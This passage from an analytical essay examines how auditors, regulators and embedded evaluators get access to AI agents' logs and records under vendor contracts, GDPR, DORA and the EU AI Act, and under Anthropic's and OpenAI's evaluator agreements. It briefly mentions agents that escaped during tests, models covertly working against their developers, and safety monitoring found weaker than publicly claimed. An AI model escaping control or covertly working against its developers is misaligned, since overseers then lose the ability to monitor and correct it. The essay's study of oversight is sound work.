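Vadlamani and colleagues expect regulators to get more access than most outside auditors, including access to documentation and logs. They distinguish functional audits, which check whether a system performs reliably, from operational audits, which cover the infrastructure around it, including its logging. An outsider with only the product can attempt a functional audit, but most of the questions about the email would need an operational one.

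Auditors have complained about access since well before companies used agents widely. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build audit tools. The paper describes a trade-off in which internal auditors get better access and more cooperation but can produce false assurance, or "audit washing", while external auditors often lack the information for a proper assessment.

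### Audit clauses in vendor contracts

A deployer usually gets access to its vendor's records through an audit clause in their contract. The clause specifies who may inspect what, how much notice the deployer must give, how often inspections may take place and who pays for them. Often, the vendor asks the deployer to start with an assurance report and allows an inspection only if the report leaves a question unanswered or a security incident has occurred.

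Other clauses can limit the audit right. Many software contracts forbid reverse engineering or unauthorized security tests, and a confidentiality clause usually covers whatever the auditor finds. The company in the email example might discover that its vendor's platform never recorded approvals, but be barred from telling the recipient. Burnat and Davidson argue that harms can recur despite documentation partly because the parties can negotiate an audit's data, its measures and the right to publish it. An audit right that the vendor helped to draft is therefore weaker than the independent audit right in their model.

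EU data protection law sets a minimum level of access. If a vendor handles personal data on a customer's behalf, Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract that lets the customer, or an auditor it appoints, inspect the vendor. The vendor must also impose the same data protection duties on its subcontractors. Article 28 would probably apply to the email, because the agent read customer records. But the inspection right concerns the vendor's data protection duties, so an auditor might be able to check who could read the stored trace but not whether the agent followed the company's approval rule.

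### DORA and the model vendor behind the supplier

Financial companies in the EU have much stronger rights. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Its Article 30 requires every contract they have with a technology supplier to describe the service, state where the supplier processes data, and provide for the return of data when the contract ends. The supplier must also help after an incident and cooperate with the customer's supervisors.

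If the service supports a "critical or important function", the contract must also give the firm, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". Such a function is roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, services or compliance with the law. The firm, auditor and supervisor can copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the supplier's operations, and no other contract term may obstruct these rights. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on a different form of assurance.

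Suppose a bank's agent handles loan applications on a vendor's platform and sends a refusal that nobody approved. If the bank classes lending as critical, its auditor can go to the vendor, find out who can delete log entries, and compare the vendor's trace with the bank's own copy. If the bank used the platform only to write marketing emails, that function would probably not be critical, so the bank would have to negotiate for the right to do this.

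Whether the right extends to the company that supplies the model depends on how the bank obtained it.

| How the bank gets the model | Reach of the audit right, for a critical function |
|---|---|
| Directly from the model vendor | Article 30 applies to that contract |
| Through a platform that calls the model vendor's servers | The platform has to secure the same rights over its subcontractor |
| Through a cloud company that runs the model itself | The right covers the cloud company; its reach to the model's developer is less clear |

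The middle row is based on supplementary rules that took effect in July 2025. They require a subcontractor that supports a critical function to give the bank and its supervisors the same access and inspection rights as the main supplier does. The European Commission removed a draft article about monitoring the whole chain of subcontractors because it thought DORA did not authorize such an article. In the last row, the developer may only license its model to the cloud company and never receive the bank's data. The cloud company would then hold the run records, so the gap matters less for an audit of one loan refusal than for questions about the model's training.

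A single bank will struggle to inspect a supplier with thousands of customers, so the rules let banks share an audit. A bank can also use certificates and the supplier's own audit reports, as long as it does not rely on those alone over time. EU supervisors also directly oversee the suppliers they consider critical to the whole financial sector. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including Microsoft and the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

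DORA does not require a vendor to record who approved a loan refusal. A bank with a zero-retention agreement could use its unrestricted right of inspection and find that the vendor had stored none of the text.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use.

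The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law, such as the GDPR, provides otherwise. The provider is the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A company that builds an agent for its own use, as most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had done, is normally both provider and deployer.

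Most of the Act's high-risk categories that matter to businesses concern decisions about people, such as hiring and credit. Many enterprise agents fall outside them. The table's classifications are an interpretation of the Act's text.

| Agent | Probably high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Writes emails to customers | No |
| Renews cloud services | No |
| Filters or ranks job applicants | Yes |
| Assigns work on the basis of employees' behaviour | Yes |
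| Assesses whether a person can repay a loan | Yes |
| Books interviews with applicants whom a recruiter has chosen | No, if it performs only a narrow procedural task and does not profile anyone |

A deployer can move an agent into a high-risk category by changing its purpose. If a company uses a general office agent to rank job applicants, it can become the provider under the law and take on the provider's logging duties. It may then depend on a vendor that didn't design the product for that use. Article 25 partly addresses this problem by requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply.

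The Act requires a log but specifies its contents less precisely than the five conditions do. It lists minimum fields, including who verified the result, only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. For a recruitment agent, the Act requires human oversight but does not explicitly require the log to identify who approved a rejection. Article 12 also does not require signatures or hash chains. A company could keep six months of compliant logs that nobody could use to determine whether its approval rule had been followed or whether an administrator had edited an entry.

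A provider or deployer has to keep only the logs "under its control," which leaves another gap. If the platform's vendor holds the trace and the deployer holds only a summary, each has to keep its own part. A model vendor that is neither provider nor deployer of the high-risk system has no direct duty to keep logs under these articles, so the provider has to arrange by contract to get what it needs.

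Authorities can demand the logs from the provider, but a rejected applicant cannot. The applicant may still be entitled to an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

None of these duties applies yet. A part of the Digital Omnibus that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices, according to *The National Law Review*. The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Harnesses change quickly, so few agents may stay exempt for long.

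Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have required employers to keep, for four years, data from automated decision systems used in employment. This includes the system's inputs and outputs, and any data used to customise it for the employer. The regulations cover systems that only help a person decide, so they would cover an agent that ranks applicants for a recruiter. If an applicant complained after a year, a California employer should still have the ranking, while a European employer that kept its log only for the AI Act's six-month minimum could already have deleted it.

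### The Commission's powers over models

Separately from the logging duties, the European Commission has been able to enforce rules on general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information from the developer of a model such as GPT or Claude. If these are insufficient, the Commission or independent experts it appoints can evaluate the model through the developer's interface or by examining source code. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

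These powers could give an outside examiner the highest level of access, but only at the model's developer. They do not entitle the Commission to the approval records of a company that uses the model to write emails. The Commission's AI Office can also supervise some AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model. This might cover a vendor's own agent product, but it would not create any logging duty beyond those in the Act.

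The Medicare breach and similar incidents may become the first test of the Commission's new powers. *The Next Web* reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped. If they are right, the new powers would not cover some of the agents whose records outsiders have most wanted to see.

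### Terms for assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have given outsiders more access than any of these laws requires. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this kind of access. Outside evaluators used to test a finished model shortly before its release, but some of the worst incidents happen earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, and testing the model alone would not reveal, for example, whether the company's monitoring covers every deployment.

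The terms used to be much tighter. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the account METR published (METR, 2026).

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company argued that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

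OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which it announced in November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks are narrower:

- Apollo Research has six people there for four months, looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers.
- METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run.
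- Transluce has a six-week pilot, described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, to review the company's internal tests of deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire will study the insides of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

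| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Access like an employee's, across the company's internal tools | Agreed separately for each assessor and task |
| Staff | METR can speak to employees | Apollo needs OpenAI's involvement for substantive talks with staff who are not pre-approved |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask for confidential information to come out, including evidence behind a conclusion |
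| Publication | No veto over METR's conclusions | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can request a delay |

The most important term in Anthropic's column is the absence of a veto, which Boero (2026) put in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR's terms do not describe the whole programme, because Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

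Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, bar OpenAI from removing a finding simply because it is unfavourable and let Apollo explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights.

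The confirmation rule sensibly guards against employees' mistakes, but it also gives the company some control over testimony that no document supports. An employee at an ordinary deployer might tell an auditor, "We switched off approvals in March because they slowed us down." Under Apollo's terms, the auditor could publish that if a settings log confirmed the change. Without one, the auditor might only be able to report that the company had declined to confirm something.

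OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics told NPR that the November terms fell well short (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The terms do differ from the promise, and for an audit, the lack of access to informal messages could matter more than the lack of another document. Employees may mention in a message that everyone ignores an approval step, but they seldom write that in a policy manual.

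### How withheld evidence changed METR's judgement

A review from before the new arrangements shows what even modest access can add. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. The researchers read the company's internal version of the report but had no wider access to its systems. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it made no redactions.

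Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the limits of the models' abilities and less to the company's safeguards and training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would have overestimated the monitoring and had no way to find out.

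Something similar happened in the same report's section on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said the acceleration was "not yet" a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Both versions could be accurate and still leave readers with different impressions. METR, which had access to the private report and much other internal data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

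Additional evidence can also help the company. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the company based on the report's evidence alone, but agreed after seeing more. Withheld evidence is therefore not always damaging. The three reviews all come from one evaluator and cover one company's models and research, not a customer's agent. They are still direct evidence that the public part of a record can make a company's case look stronger or weaker than it is.

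Readers of METR's conclusions still lack access to much of the evidence behind them. METR published a separate assessment of the research speed-up in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. When a committee of the British parliament asked for the full text, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused because the material was commercially sensitive, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the report but did not prevent the company from sharing it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

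METR has tried to make redactions open to criticism. In a review of a different Anthropic report in March, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and judged the redactions on several criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the company's stated reasons. Such a review gives readers a second opinion on whether the company had a good reason to withhold the evidence, though they still can't see it themselves.

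### From a few laboratories to thousands of deployers

According to Bot Mutiny, METR's November assessment included some fifteen interviews and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks, or roughly 27 person-weeks. Auditing 10,000 companies on that scale once a year would require about 6,000 full-time staff, assuming 46 working weeks a year. Few organisations have people with the necessary skills, and most deployers would have trouble justifying the expense for an agent that writes emails.

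An ordinary audit should take much less work, mainly because its questions are narrower. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" AI laboratories is premature, because they do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could verify or falsify. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A deployer's claim that "a person approves every email containing customer data" is far easier to test, because an auditor can match approvals to the mail gateway's records.

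Many deployers also need much of the same audit work. If 200 companies run agents on one platform, an auditor can examine the platform's logging and access controls once and share the results, as DORA allows banks to do. Each company would still need its own check of settings, permissions and staff procedures, but that check could be cheap if the vendor supplied a standard export and the auditor had a standard test to run on it. Such standards were rare in the past. Ojewale and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 152 audit practitioners in which only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit.

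The payment arrangement for METR's November assessment is harder to copy. METR took no fee from Anthropic, only free use of Anthropic's models, and a donor-funded nonprofit cannot do that for thousands of companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. It also acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent work. Most deployers would presumably pay their own auditors, as companies do for financial audits and SOC 2 reports, which gives auditors who want to be hired again a reason to be lenient.

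A deployer might also be tempted to hire the firm that installed its agent to assess it. Accenture, for example, helps businesses deploy AI, so it could end up assessing approval controls that its own consultants designed. Anthropic's criteria for its evaluators would exclude anyone who holds equity in Anthropic or depends on it financially or operationally. If ordinary deployers applied the rule against dependence strictly, they would exclude many of the firms best placed to assess agents at scale.

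An assessor that refuses a fee may still lack independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), SE Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that some have close social ties to employees of AI companies (which METR itself discloses), and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges objects that a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. METR's willingness to publish unwelcome findings counts against the strongest version of this criticism, but the point about authority is right. Where access depends on an invitation, a company with poor records can decline to issue one. Thousands of deployers with no public profile would feel little pressure to invite assessors, so contracts and laws matter more for them than the laboratories' example.

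The rules on publication would transfer more easily than the rest, because adopting them takes almost no resources. A deployer could agree in advance that its auditor may publish conclusions without a veto, that redactions need a stated reason, and that the auditor may disclose when a redaction affects the result. Most deployers would resist publishing a full audit, and few members of the public would read one. For the disputed email, it would be enough to let an auditor compare the company's edited extract with the original trace and tell the recipient whether the company had removed anything relevant to the complaint.
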